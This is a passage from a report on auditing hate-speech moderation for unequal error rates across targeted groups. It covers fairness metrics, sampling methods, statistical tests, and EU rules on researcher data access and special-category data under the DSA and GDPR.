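| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 800 of 980 = 82% | 80 of 278 = 29% |

An auditor can compare two rates by subtracting or dividing, but should always publish the rates themselves. A ratio can be misleading because it depends on whether the auditor counts removals or posts left up, as with the impact ratio. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system, highlights the largest gap between any two groups rather than merging the groups' rates into a single fairness score, because that would hide the differences the audit was meant to find.

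### Why equal error rates rule out equal precision

Whether the platform in the example treats the two groups equally depends on how errors are measured. A harmless post has a 2% chance of removal whichever group it is about. But most removals of posts about group B are mistakes, while most removals of posts about group A are correct. This is because there are far fewer attacks on group B to find, while the number of harmless posts that the software can mistake for attacks is about the same for both groups.

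No improvement short of near-perfect software would remove this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that connects the four rates, where p is prevalence:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Two groups with different prevalence can have equal precision and equal false negative rates only if their false positive rates differ. This follows from the equation, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the same point. To reach 82% precision for group B while still catching 80 of the 100 attacks, the platform would have to reduce the number of harmless posts it wrongly removes from 198 to 18. Its false positive rate for group B would then be 0.18%, one eleventh of the rate for group A. At group A's 2% rate, precision for group B could not exceed 34% even if the platform caught every attack.

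Chouldechova was trying to resolve a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the software answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of the black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

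Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. Applied to moderation, it concerns three conditions:

- A score means the same thing for every group, so that 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 break the rule whichever group they are about.
- Harmless posts get the same average score in every group.
- Rule-breaking posts get the same average score in every group.

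All three conditions can hold at once only if the software predicts perfectly or the groups have equal prevalence. They can all nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly applies. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

A platform accused of bias and its critics can therefore usually each find a measure that supports their side. For over-enforcement, the false positive rate is the better basis for comparing groups, because it measures the risk that a harmless post will be flagged. Precision is more useful for deciding where to put human reviewers. Precision for posts about group B is only 29%, so people should check those flagged posts before the platform acts on them. If a platform published only precision and recall for each group, a reader could easily mistake a difference in prevalence for bias. Publishing prevalence as well would solve this,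 because anyone could then calculate the false positive rate from Chouldechova's equation.

### Comparing like with like

Groups can also have different error rates because they are targeted by different kinds of posts. If a platform misses 10% of explicit attacks and 50% of veiled ones, regardless of the target, it will miss a larger share of attacks on groups that receive a higher proportion of veiled ones.

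| | Explicit attacks missed | Veiled attacks missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 14% |
| Group B | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30% |

An auditor can check for this by reweighting the data so that both groups have the same mix of attacks. If half of the attacks on each group were veiled, both rates would be 30%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend this kind of reweighting alongside the ordinary rates for each group. They also warn that equal rates don't prove fairness, since a platform could do worse on every kind of attack against one group and still have the same overall rate for both if the other group faces attacks that are harder to detect.

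Even when the adjusted rate helps to explain a gap, members of group B still see a larger share of the attacks on them, and a neutral system with that effect may amount to indirect discrimination. An auditor should therefore publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rates, and say which features of the posts the adjustment took into account.

Neither rate is reliable if the sample is skewed. For example, an auditor might receive only posts that users reported. If people report attacks on Jews much more readily than attacks on Roma, the sample would omit most attacks on Roma, and no reweighting of the reported posts could show how the platform handled the rest. As Pfohl and colleagues explain, correcting for a skewed sample requires knowing how it was selected.

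### Why missed posts are expensive to find

Over-enforcement is fairly easy to measure. The auditor has people judge a random sample of the posts the platform acted against, and the share of actions they judge correct is the precision. Multiplying the share of wrongful actions by the total number of actions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the number of harmless posts, which on most platforms is close to the number of all posts, gives the false positive rate.

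There is no equivalent list of missed violations. The auditor has to search for them among all the posts the platform left up, or sample posts before any moderation. Sekwenz and colleagues call a sample taken before moderation ex ante and a sample of what remains online ex post. An ex ante sample contains both kinds of error, but normally only the platform can supply one.

The number of rule-breaking posts an auditor needs depends on the margin of error. For a false negative rate of about 20%, measured to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the calculation is:

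1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² = 246 rule-breaking posts

If 0.1% of the posts about a group break the rule, reviewers would have to read about 246,000 random posts about that group to find about 246 violations. At 30 seconds per post, this would take 2,050 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Each additional group would take the same amount of time.

Comparing two groups takes even more posts, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the platform misses 20% of attacks on one group and 25% of attacks on the other. An auditor might want an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there were none:

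(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 rule-breaking posts per group

If 0.1% of posts violate the rules, detecting a difference in error rates between groups by random sampling can require reading over a million posts about each group. A platform that checked only a few thousand random posts could honestly report finding no significant difference, because a sample that small could hardly have revealed one.

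Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed in six Reddit communities. In the politics community, moderators had removed at most 10% of attacks, and 7% of the comments still visible were attacks. In the legal advice community, they had removed at most 84% of attacks, and 1.5% of visible comments were attacks. The removal figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as correct. The paper uses "false negative rate" for the share of visible comments that are attacks, which is confusing because the term normally means the share of attacks that moderators missed. In the politics community, the rate is 7% by the paper's definition and at least 90% by the usual one.

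### Sampling by classifier score

An auditor can reduce the reading by searching hardest where violations are most likely. Wei and colleagues recommend this method:

1. A classifier scores every post that the platform left up.
2. The auditor sorts the posts into bands by score.
3. Reviewers judge a small random sample from each band to find out roughly how common violations are there.
4. The auditor draws a larger random sample, with more posts from the bands that contribute most to the uncertainty. These are bands with many posts, or with a fairly even mix of violations and harmless posts.
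5. The auditor multiplies the share of violations found in each band by the number of posts in that band, and adds up the results.

The last step, reweighting, corrects for searching some bands more thoroughly than others. In an invented example, a platform has left up a million posts about one group.

| Score band | Posts left up | Posts reviewed | Violations found | Estimated missed violations |
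|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 100 (20%) | 2,000 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 900 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 106 | 3,800 |

Without reweighting, the auditor would conclude that 5.3% of the posts were violations, when the reweighted estimate is 0.38%. Suppose the platform also removed 16,000 posts about the group, and a separate sample shows that 95% of these removals were correct. The platform therefore caught 15,200 violations and missed 3,800, so its false negative rate is 20%.

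This estimate is least certain in the low band, where the single violation that reviewers found represents 900 posts. The false negative rate would be 16% if they had found none and 24% if they had found two. The auditor should therefore spend most of any additional effort on the low band, even though reviewers will find almost no violations there. For the same reason, the savings are useful but moderate. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version of the method halved the number of posts to review, and in the Reddit communities it saved between 15% and 42%.

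A biased classifier need not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgement on a random sample of posts from every score band. But if the classifier gives low scores to attacks on disabled people, more of those attacks will be in the low band, and the estimate for disabled people will be less precise than the estimates for other groups. An auditor may then have to review more posts about disabled people, the group that existing software protects worst.

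Pinterest uses a related method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that each post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. In the estimate, a sampled post that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, and one that had a 1 in 1,000 chance counts a thousand times. Every post has some chance of selection, including posts without a score. Samples selected using both views and risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. The company can also break down a single sample by country or other categories, so a sample with group labels could provide figures for several groups at once.

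At Pinterest, a large language model judges most of the sampled posts and people check some of its answers. This is cheap, but small errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violations, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts will report a prevalence of 0.19%. The auditor can correct this if people have measured the model's own error rates:

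True prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

A group-level audit would require people to measure the model's errors separately for each group. Otherwise, a model that more often mistakes harmless posts about Muslims for violations would make it seem that the platform leaves up more violating posts about Muslims.

### Swapping the group word

A counterfactual test changes only the group a sentence mentions, so other differences between posts don't affect the comparison. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Under their definition, a classifier passes if the scores of two such sentences never differ by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

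Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services with 34 pairs of words. They reported results for harmless and hateful sentences separately, which is sensible because swapping the word made less difference in hateful sentences. If the rest of a sentence already brings the score close to 1, the group word can hardly raise it further.

A change in score does not necessarily change the decision, since a sentence whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 stays up if the platform's threshold is 0.8. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) therefore compared decisions rather than scores. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each written out for seven groups. For each template, they subtracted the average result for the other six groups from a group's own result (1 for an error, 0 for a correct decision). A group's excess error is the average of these differences over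 all templates. For example, if a model misses an insult only when it is aimed at women or one other group, the excess for women on that template is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

By this measure, one of the four models tested missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared, because they had come largely from templates with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck contains only for some groups. Comparing all the test sentences would have mixed the effect of the group with the effect of the slurs.

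A test that only swaps words cannot measure how often a platform removes a friendly greeting between gay men that uses a reclaimed slur, because the slur has no equivalent for most other groups. Garg and colleagues describe a related problem with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is often an insult, so a good classifier should treat them differently. The researchers suggest concentrating on harmless sentences, where such asymmetries are less common.

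A classifier can pass a counterfactual test and still have unequal error rates on real posts, or fail the test and have equal ones. For example, it could treat both sentences in every test pair identically but miss more attacks on disabled people because the real attacks use phrases that were not in the test. Counterfactual tests are best for finding out whether the group word itself causes mistakes, but an auditor needs real posts to measure how many mistakes users face.

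### Scores that don't depend on a threshold

Researchers often test a classifier without choosing a threshold, because each platform can set its own. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen rule-breaking post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC calculated separately for each group can be perfect even when no single threshold works for all of them. Suppose harmless posts about Muslims score 0.6 and attacks on Muslims score 0.9, while harmless posts about other groups score 0.2 and attacks on those groups score 0.5. Each group's AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.4 would remove every harmless post about Muslims, and a threshold of 0.7 would miss every attack on the other groups.

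Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed two tests for bias in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The first measures how reliably a classifier rates rule-breaking posts about everyone else as more likely to break the rules than harmless posts about a given group. A low score suggests over-enforcement on posts about that group. The second compares rule-breaking posts about the group with harmless posts about everyone else, and a low score suggests under-enforcement.

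Measures of how well a model ranks attacks above harmless posts can still miss smaller differences between groups. Suppose all attacks score above 0.7, harmless posts about group A score below 0.3, and harmless posts about group B score between 0.3 and 0.5. Every attack ranks above every harmless post, but if a platform removes posts that score above 0.4, the only harmless posts it removes will be about group B. Borkan and colleagues added two measures of the average shift between groups' scores for such cases, but found that these can also miss a difference when one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average.

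An earlier measure, pinned AUC, mixes the group's posts with an equal number of posts drawn from the whole dataset. Some of its inventors later showed that the result depends on how many of the group's posts are harmless. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), they deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay". The classifier's pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

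Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC for their group results and avoided this flaw by balancing hateful and harmless posts within each group. But pinned AUC mixes a group's posts with other posts, so the 49% they reported for Google's service on posts about Jewish people doesn't describe those posts alone. It is therefore weaker evidence that the service ranked them at random. For a platform already in operation, an auditor should measure errors at the threshold the platform uses and treat AUC as a diagnostic tool.

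### Views and severity

Counting posts gives the same weight to an insult that nobody read and one that reached a hundred thousand people. Suppose a platform misses 20 of 100 attacks on each of two groups. If each missed attack on the first group gets 50 views, the total is 1,000 views. If one missed attack on the second group gets 100,000 views and the others get 50 each, the total is 100,950. The false negative rates are equal, but users see the missed attacks on the second group far more often. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence as the views of rule-breaking posts divided by all views. A single popular post can dominate this measure, so an auditor should also report the number of posts.

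Weighting errors by views understates over-enforcement, because the faster the platform removes a harmless post, the fewer views it gets and the less the error counts. A better measure counts the harmless posts the platform acted against and the people who wrote them.

The severity of the action also matters. A platform might wrongly act against 2% of harmless posts about each of two groups, but mostly reduce the reach of posts about one and suspend the users who posted about the other. Separate error rates for each type of action are easier to defend than a single score that combines them. A combined score has to weight the actions, such as by counting a suspension as ten times as bad as reduced reach. That weight is a value judgement, and small changes to it could reverse the ranking of the groups.

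### Small and overlapping groups

An error rate from a small sample can be almost meaningless. If reviewers find 30 attacks on Sikhs and the platform missed 6, the false negative rate in the sample is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 37%. Even if the platform had missed none of the 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, calculates error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. That minimum is reasonable for publishing a figure but far too low for ranking groups.

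Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a platform misses 40% of attacks overall and the sample contains three attacks on Sikhs. If the platform missed attacks on Sikhs at the same 40% rate, it would still miss all three about 6% of the time by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how to calculate before an audit how extreme a small group's result must be to count as evidence of bias. The auditor can then collect more posts about the group or combine several months of data. If neither is possible, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive, not as a finding of no difference.

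Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Eight ethnic or religious groups, three categories of gender and two of disability make 48 combinations. Measuring the false negative rate for all 48 to within 5 percentage points would take up to about 11,800 rule-breaking posts in total. Choosing a few combinations in advance, such as Muslim women, based on complaints or earlier research, is more practical. A post attacking Muslim women should then count towards the figures for Muslims, for women and for Muslim women, so the rows in the auditor's table will add up to more than the total number of posts.

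### Many comparisons, many false alarms

With eight groups, there are 28 pairs to compare. If an auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% level, an average of 1.4 pairs will show a statistically significant difference even if the platform treats every group the same. Testing both kinds of error doubles that average to 2.8. A critic looking for a large gap or a company looking for a favorable comparison will probably find one among the results.

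*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* tests every pair of groups and uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes it harder for any one result to count as significant. It tests false positives only on harmless posts and false negatives only on rule-breaking ones, because including all posts would make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The study uses Fisher's exact test, which suits a simple random sample. An auditor who samples by classifier score needs a test that accounts for the sampling weights.

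A less strict correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, whereas Holm-Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Suppose an auditor compares each of eight groups with a fixed benchmark, and the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.017 and 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) The procedure works as follows:

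1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 1/8 of 0.05, the second with 2/8 of 0.05, and so on. The first four limits are 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.01875 and 0.025.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that group and all the groups before it.

This flags three groups. Without correction the auditor would flag four, and with Holm-Bonferroni only one. A regulator deciding where to investigate further might prefer the less strict method, since an unnecessary investigation does less harm than overlooking a disadvantaged group. The stricter method would be more appropriate for deciding whether to impose a fine.

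In very large samples, even gaps too small to matter can be statistically significant. With a million harmless posts about each group, for example, false positive rates of 2% and 2.05% would be significantly different. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerated size. Two of the methods it compares raised too many false alarms at the group sizes it simulated, so the choice of test matters. The regulator or auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise a company could ask for one just above its own gap.

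### Why appeals are a poor substitute

The share of removals reversed on appeal is a convenient measure of over-enforcement because platforms already count reversals, but it can rank two groups in the wrong order because some groups appeal more readily than others. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts by members of each of two groups, and every justified appeal succeeds. If 200 of the first group's posts were wrongly removed and 10% of those removals are appealed, 20 are reversed. If 100 of the second group's posts were wrongly removed and half of those removals are appealed, 50 are reversed. The second group has the higher reversal rate, although the first had twice as many posts wrongly removed.

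| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Authors who appeal a wrongful removal | 50 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| Authors who appeal a correct removal | 90 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 5% | 2% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 36% | 20% |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes about group D, but both reversal rates make it look as if group C gets the worse treatment. People may not appeal because they don't know they can, find the form hard to use in their second language, or expect to lose. Members of a group that has had bad experiences with moderation may appeal less, which would make the platform's record look better.

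The expert group that advised Facebook in 2019, quoted by Davy, wanted the company to publish reversal rates, but not as "the sole public metric of accuracy". This is still good advice, because reversal rates cover only the removals that people appealed. An auditor can correct this bias by reviewing a random sample of all removals, appealed or not. Comparing the sample with the appeal records would also show which groups rarely challenge wrongful removals.

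### What an audit should report

Auditors should at least state which version of the rule they applied, what period the audit covers, and whether they measured first decisions or outcomes after appeal. They should also explain how they drew the sample, who judged the posts, and how they decided which group each post was about. The table below shows the figures they should give for each group. It continues the example of groups A and B, treating the 10,000 posts about each as a random sample taken before moderation. The last five rows add more invented figures, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

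| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts (prevalence) | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| False positive rate | 2% (1.7–2.3%) | 2% (1.7–2.3%) |
| False negative rate | 20% (18–23%) | 20% (13–29%) |
| Precision | 82% (79–84%) | 29% (24–34%) |
| Missed posts | 200 | 20 |
| Wrongful removals | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongful reductions in reach | 50 | 40 |
| Wrongful account suspensions | 10 | 98 |
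| Share of views that went to missed posts | 2% | 3% |
| Posts on which reviewers disagreed | 4% | 6% |

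## Can auditors lawfully get the data they need?

A hired auditor or the European Commission can lawfully get almost everything a group-level audit needs from a very large platform. Independent researchers have a legal route to much of the same data, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no applications for internal data. The hardest information to get is which group each speaker belongs to, because platforms seldom record users' religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and EU law restricts attempts to find out.

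### Who can get what

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must give its hired auditor access to all relevant data. The Commission can demand data, inspect a company's offices and order it to give access to its databases and algorithms. Researchers can apply to a regulator under Article 40(4) for non-public data, or to the platform under Article 40(12) for data that anyone can see on the service.

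| Data | Hired auditor | Commission | Vetted researcher, Article 40(4) | Researcher using public data, Article 40(12) | Outsider sending test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | Yes | Yes | If approved | Public posts | Own test posts |
| Posts removed | If the platform kept them | If the platform kept them | If approved and kept | Only copies made before removal | Own test posts |
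| Scores and thresholds | Yes | Yes | If approved | No | Scores, from some commercial services |
| Policy and model versions | Yes | Yes | If approved | Published policies | Published policies |
| Actions and appeals | Yes | Yes | If approved | Statements of reasons, without the posts | Actions on test posts |
| Targeted group | From the text | From the text | From the text | From the text | Chosen in advance |
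| Speaker group | If the platform has it | If the platform has it | If the platform has it | From volunteers | No |

Researchers can use public data to study some removals. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that platforms must provide these data in real time where technically possible. A researcher could copy posts about a group within minutes of publication and check a week later which ones are gone. But users will have deleted some of the missing posts themselves. The method would also miss posts that software blocks during upload, before anyone sees them, and these fastest removals are probably the most automated.

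### From application to data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data. Researchers at a Dutch university, for example, could use it to seek data for comparing Instagram's error rates for posts about Muslims and posts about disabled people.

Researchers first have to decide what to ask for. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, but it need not be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. The European Commission's examples in recital 13 include data on "algorithmic or other content moderation systems and processes", changelogs (records of changes to a system) and archives of moderated content. This covers most of what the audit needs. A changelog might show that Instagram lowered its threshold halfway through the period. The recital isn't binding, but a platform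 would struggle to argue that Article 40 excludes removed posts altogether.

The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the Dutch coordinator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish one, because Instagram has its EU establishment in Ireland. The Irish regulator decides in both cases. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

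- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data and the time frame are necessary and proportionate;
- study a systemic risk in the EU or measures against one;
- publish their results free of charge.

Discrimination is one of the risks in Article 34, so the project's subject qualifies. Proportionality is harder to show, because a good audit may need hundreds of thousands of random posts about each group. A regulator might consider that excessive, especially if some of the posts were visible only to friends. The researchers could justify the number in their application, or ask Instagram to sample by classifier score, which needs fewer posts.

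The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the application, it sends Instagram a reasoned request setting the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.

Instagram then has 15 days to ask for an amendment under Article 40(5) of the Digital Services Act. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities for the security of the service or for confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In recital 21, the European Commission explains that commercial considerations may justify a more secure form of access, but not an automatic refusal. Thresholds are likely to be disputed, since people who knew them could try to write attacks that score just below them. The researchers could reply that they need to see the thresholds but don't need to publish them.

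A platform could also use the first ground to refuse a request for group labels, and Meta could truthfully say that it has none. Ofcom can make a platform generate missing data, but the Irish regulator cannot do so under this procedure. The researchers should therefore ask for the posts and do the labelling themselves.

If the regulator rejects the amendment, Instagram has five working days to propose mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start the talks, and up to 40 more to reach an agreement. The regulator can decline to take part, and Instagram pays for the mediation.

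These limits, including the regulator's 15 days to answer the amendment request, add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or almost eight months without any extension or court case. Users have six months to complain about a removal, so a platform that keeps removed posts just long enough to handle complaints could have deleted the sample by then. The regulation does not require platforms to preserve data while an application is pending. Applicants should therefore request future posts as well as past ones, if the regulator accepts that.

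### Working in a secure environment

The regulator also decides how the researchers will access the data. It may let the platform send the data to the university, or it may require a secure processing environment, a protected system where the researchers can work with the data without receiving a copy. The operator of that environment must log every access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must supply codebooks and changelogs, and it may not ban standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it to.

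Such an environment is easier for a statistician to use than for a panel of raters. Each user needs an individual identity, and vetted researchers must be affiliated with a research organisation. An audit that wants several Muslim and several disabled people to judge the posts would first have to affiliate them with a research organisation. This may be possible without employing them, because in recital 11 the European Commission also accepts "any other form of legal association". But it adds paperwork and may discourage people who would have been willing to judge fifty posts at home.

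Researchers can study existing data in a secure environment, but the regulation does not clearly entitle them to run new test posts through a platform's classifier. They can request the results of tests the platform has already run. Hired auditors and the Commission are better placed to run new tests.

### What has happened since October 2025

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a refused request in detail in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal became available, to study paid political content on TikTok. Besides posts, they wanted content that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, both of which a group-level audit would need. Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, data security and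 the justification for the data and time frames.

One failure was that the team could not prove their status as researchers, because they had submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and the decision fell under Irish law. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure with a heavy burden of proof, and that a university's lawyers and data protection officers should help with it from the start. None of the five grounds they list rules out moderation data as such, so the refusal is more useful as a guide to how to apply than as evidence of what data researchers can get.

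The Irish regulator can be more flexible than this case suggests. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the relevant Irish law, allows the regulator to ask applicants for missing information before it decides, and gives refused applicants 14 days to request a review.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The spread of illegal content was one of the main subjects. A Commission official confirmed to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained access. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a lecture that coordinators had still approved none of the applications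 for non-public data, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*.

Platforms therefore had no reasoned requests during those eleven months that they could seek to amend, take to mediation or challenge in court. Nobody knows yet how strictly Coimisiún na Meán will examine a claim that thresholds are trade secrets, or whether an Irish court would agree.

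Part of the delay arises because researchers must request specific data without knowing what the platform holds, which *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) calls the standoff problem. The catalogues should solve this, but Bruns reports that they are still underdeveloped and superficial. An auditor who doesn't know whether a platform stores each post's score or only the final decision can hardly write a precise request for scores.

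Platforms may also offer less data than an audit needs. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Digital Services Act nor the 2025 regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms use this to narrow the term to aggregated and anonymised datasets. A table of removals per country would satisfy that narrow definition, but nobody could use it to check whether a removal was right. Recital 13 supports a wider reading, since its examples include individual users' exposure to content and archives of moderated posts.

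### The fine on X and access to public data

The Commission has enforced access to public data more firmly, and it fined X in December 2025 partly for restricting researchers' access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts. The Commission held that a platform may not ban scraping by contract or use prices to restrict research. X had to submit an action plan by mid-April 2026, and it has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

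The decision should help civil society organisations in particular. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, a platform may not reject applicants for public data just because they lack an institutional affiliation or are outside the EU. An organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred could therefore get public posts under Article 40(12), even though it would not normally qualify as a research organisation under Article 40(4). It could count the attacks on each targeted group that remain online and publish the figures, but it could not measure over-enforcement this way.

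In practice, access depends heavily on the platform. Another post by Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications for data, whereas TikTok approves about three quarters. But a high approval rate doesn't guarantee good data. In October 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the European Commission's preliminary finding that neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers adequate access to public data.

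Researchers have also sued for access to public data, as when Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, took X to court in Germany over posts about elections. Such lawsuits can make a platform open its public data sooner than a Commission investigation would, but they can't provide the removed posts or scores that Article 40(4) covers.

### Labelling whom a post targets

Once auditors have the posts, they can usually label the group each post targets by reading it. Software can also do the labeling, with people checking a sample. Searching for words such as "Muslim" or "disabled" takes the least work, but it can make a platform look much better than it is.

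Suppose users write 100 attacks on a group, of which 60 name the group and 40 only hint at it. The platform misses 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, so its false negative rate is 30%. An auditor who searches for the group's name will find only the 60 and report a rate of 10%. Raters should therefore label the targets of attacks in a sample drawn without keywords, which takes longer.

These labels can still involve sensitive information. The woman who was insulted on the tram reveals her religion by mentioning her headscarf, and an attack on a named gay man reveals his sexual orientation. But the auditor doesn't have to add anything about either person beyond what the post contains. Names and account numbers can also be removed before raters see the posts, and the labels can be kept apart from any record of who wrote what.

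### What Article 9 of the GDPR forbids

Labelling the speaker is different because it usually means recording a new fact about a person. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify people. Information about disability normally counts as health data. Sex, age and language are not on the list, so a platform can compare its errors for women and men under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

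Inferred data can fall under Article 9 too. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. An auditor who infers from a surname that a user is probably Muslim is therefore likely to be processing special category data, even if the inference is wrong.

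Anyone who processes such data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9.

| Who processes the data | Legal basis | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Platform giving data to a vetted researcher | Legal obligation | Substantial public interest |
| Vetted researcher | Public task or legitimate interests | Substantial public interest, or research |
| Platform or auditor asking users directly | Consent | Explicit consent |
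| Auditor relying on what users have openly published | Often legitimate interests | Data the person has manifestly made public |

The first row comes from recital 30 of the 2025 regulation and the second from recital 15. Under recital 30, a platform can't refuse a reasoned request merely because some posts reveal people's religion. The researchers still have to name their own legal basis and show that they have assessed the risks. The exceptions for research and substantial public interest depend on EU or national law that contains safeguards, so lawyers for universities in different member states may reach different conclusions.

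Recital 30 applies only to data that a regulator has requested for researchers, so it does not cover a hired auditor or a platform that wants to test its own classifier for bias against Black users. Either could argue that the duty to assess discrimination under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act creates a substantial public interest. However, Article 34 does not mention special category data or set safeguards for it, so a cautious legal department would probably insist on explicit consent.

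The data protection authorities have not clearly closed this gap. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the board of European data protection authorities adopted in September, treat very large platforms' risk assessments mainly as a matter of protecting privacy. A platform that identifies a systemic risk will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the dangers to the people whose data it uses. That assessment would be a sensible place to explain why an audit needs speaker labels, how many people the audit covers and when the labels will be deleted.

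### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Article 10(5)). Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, restrict access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. But content moderation is not a high-risk use, so platforms cannot rely on this permission for a hate speech classifier.

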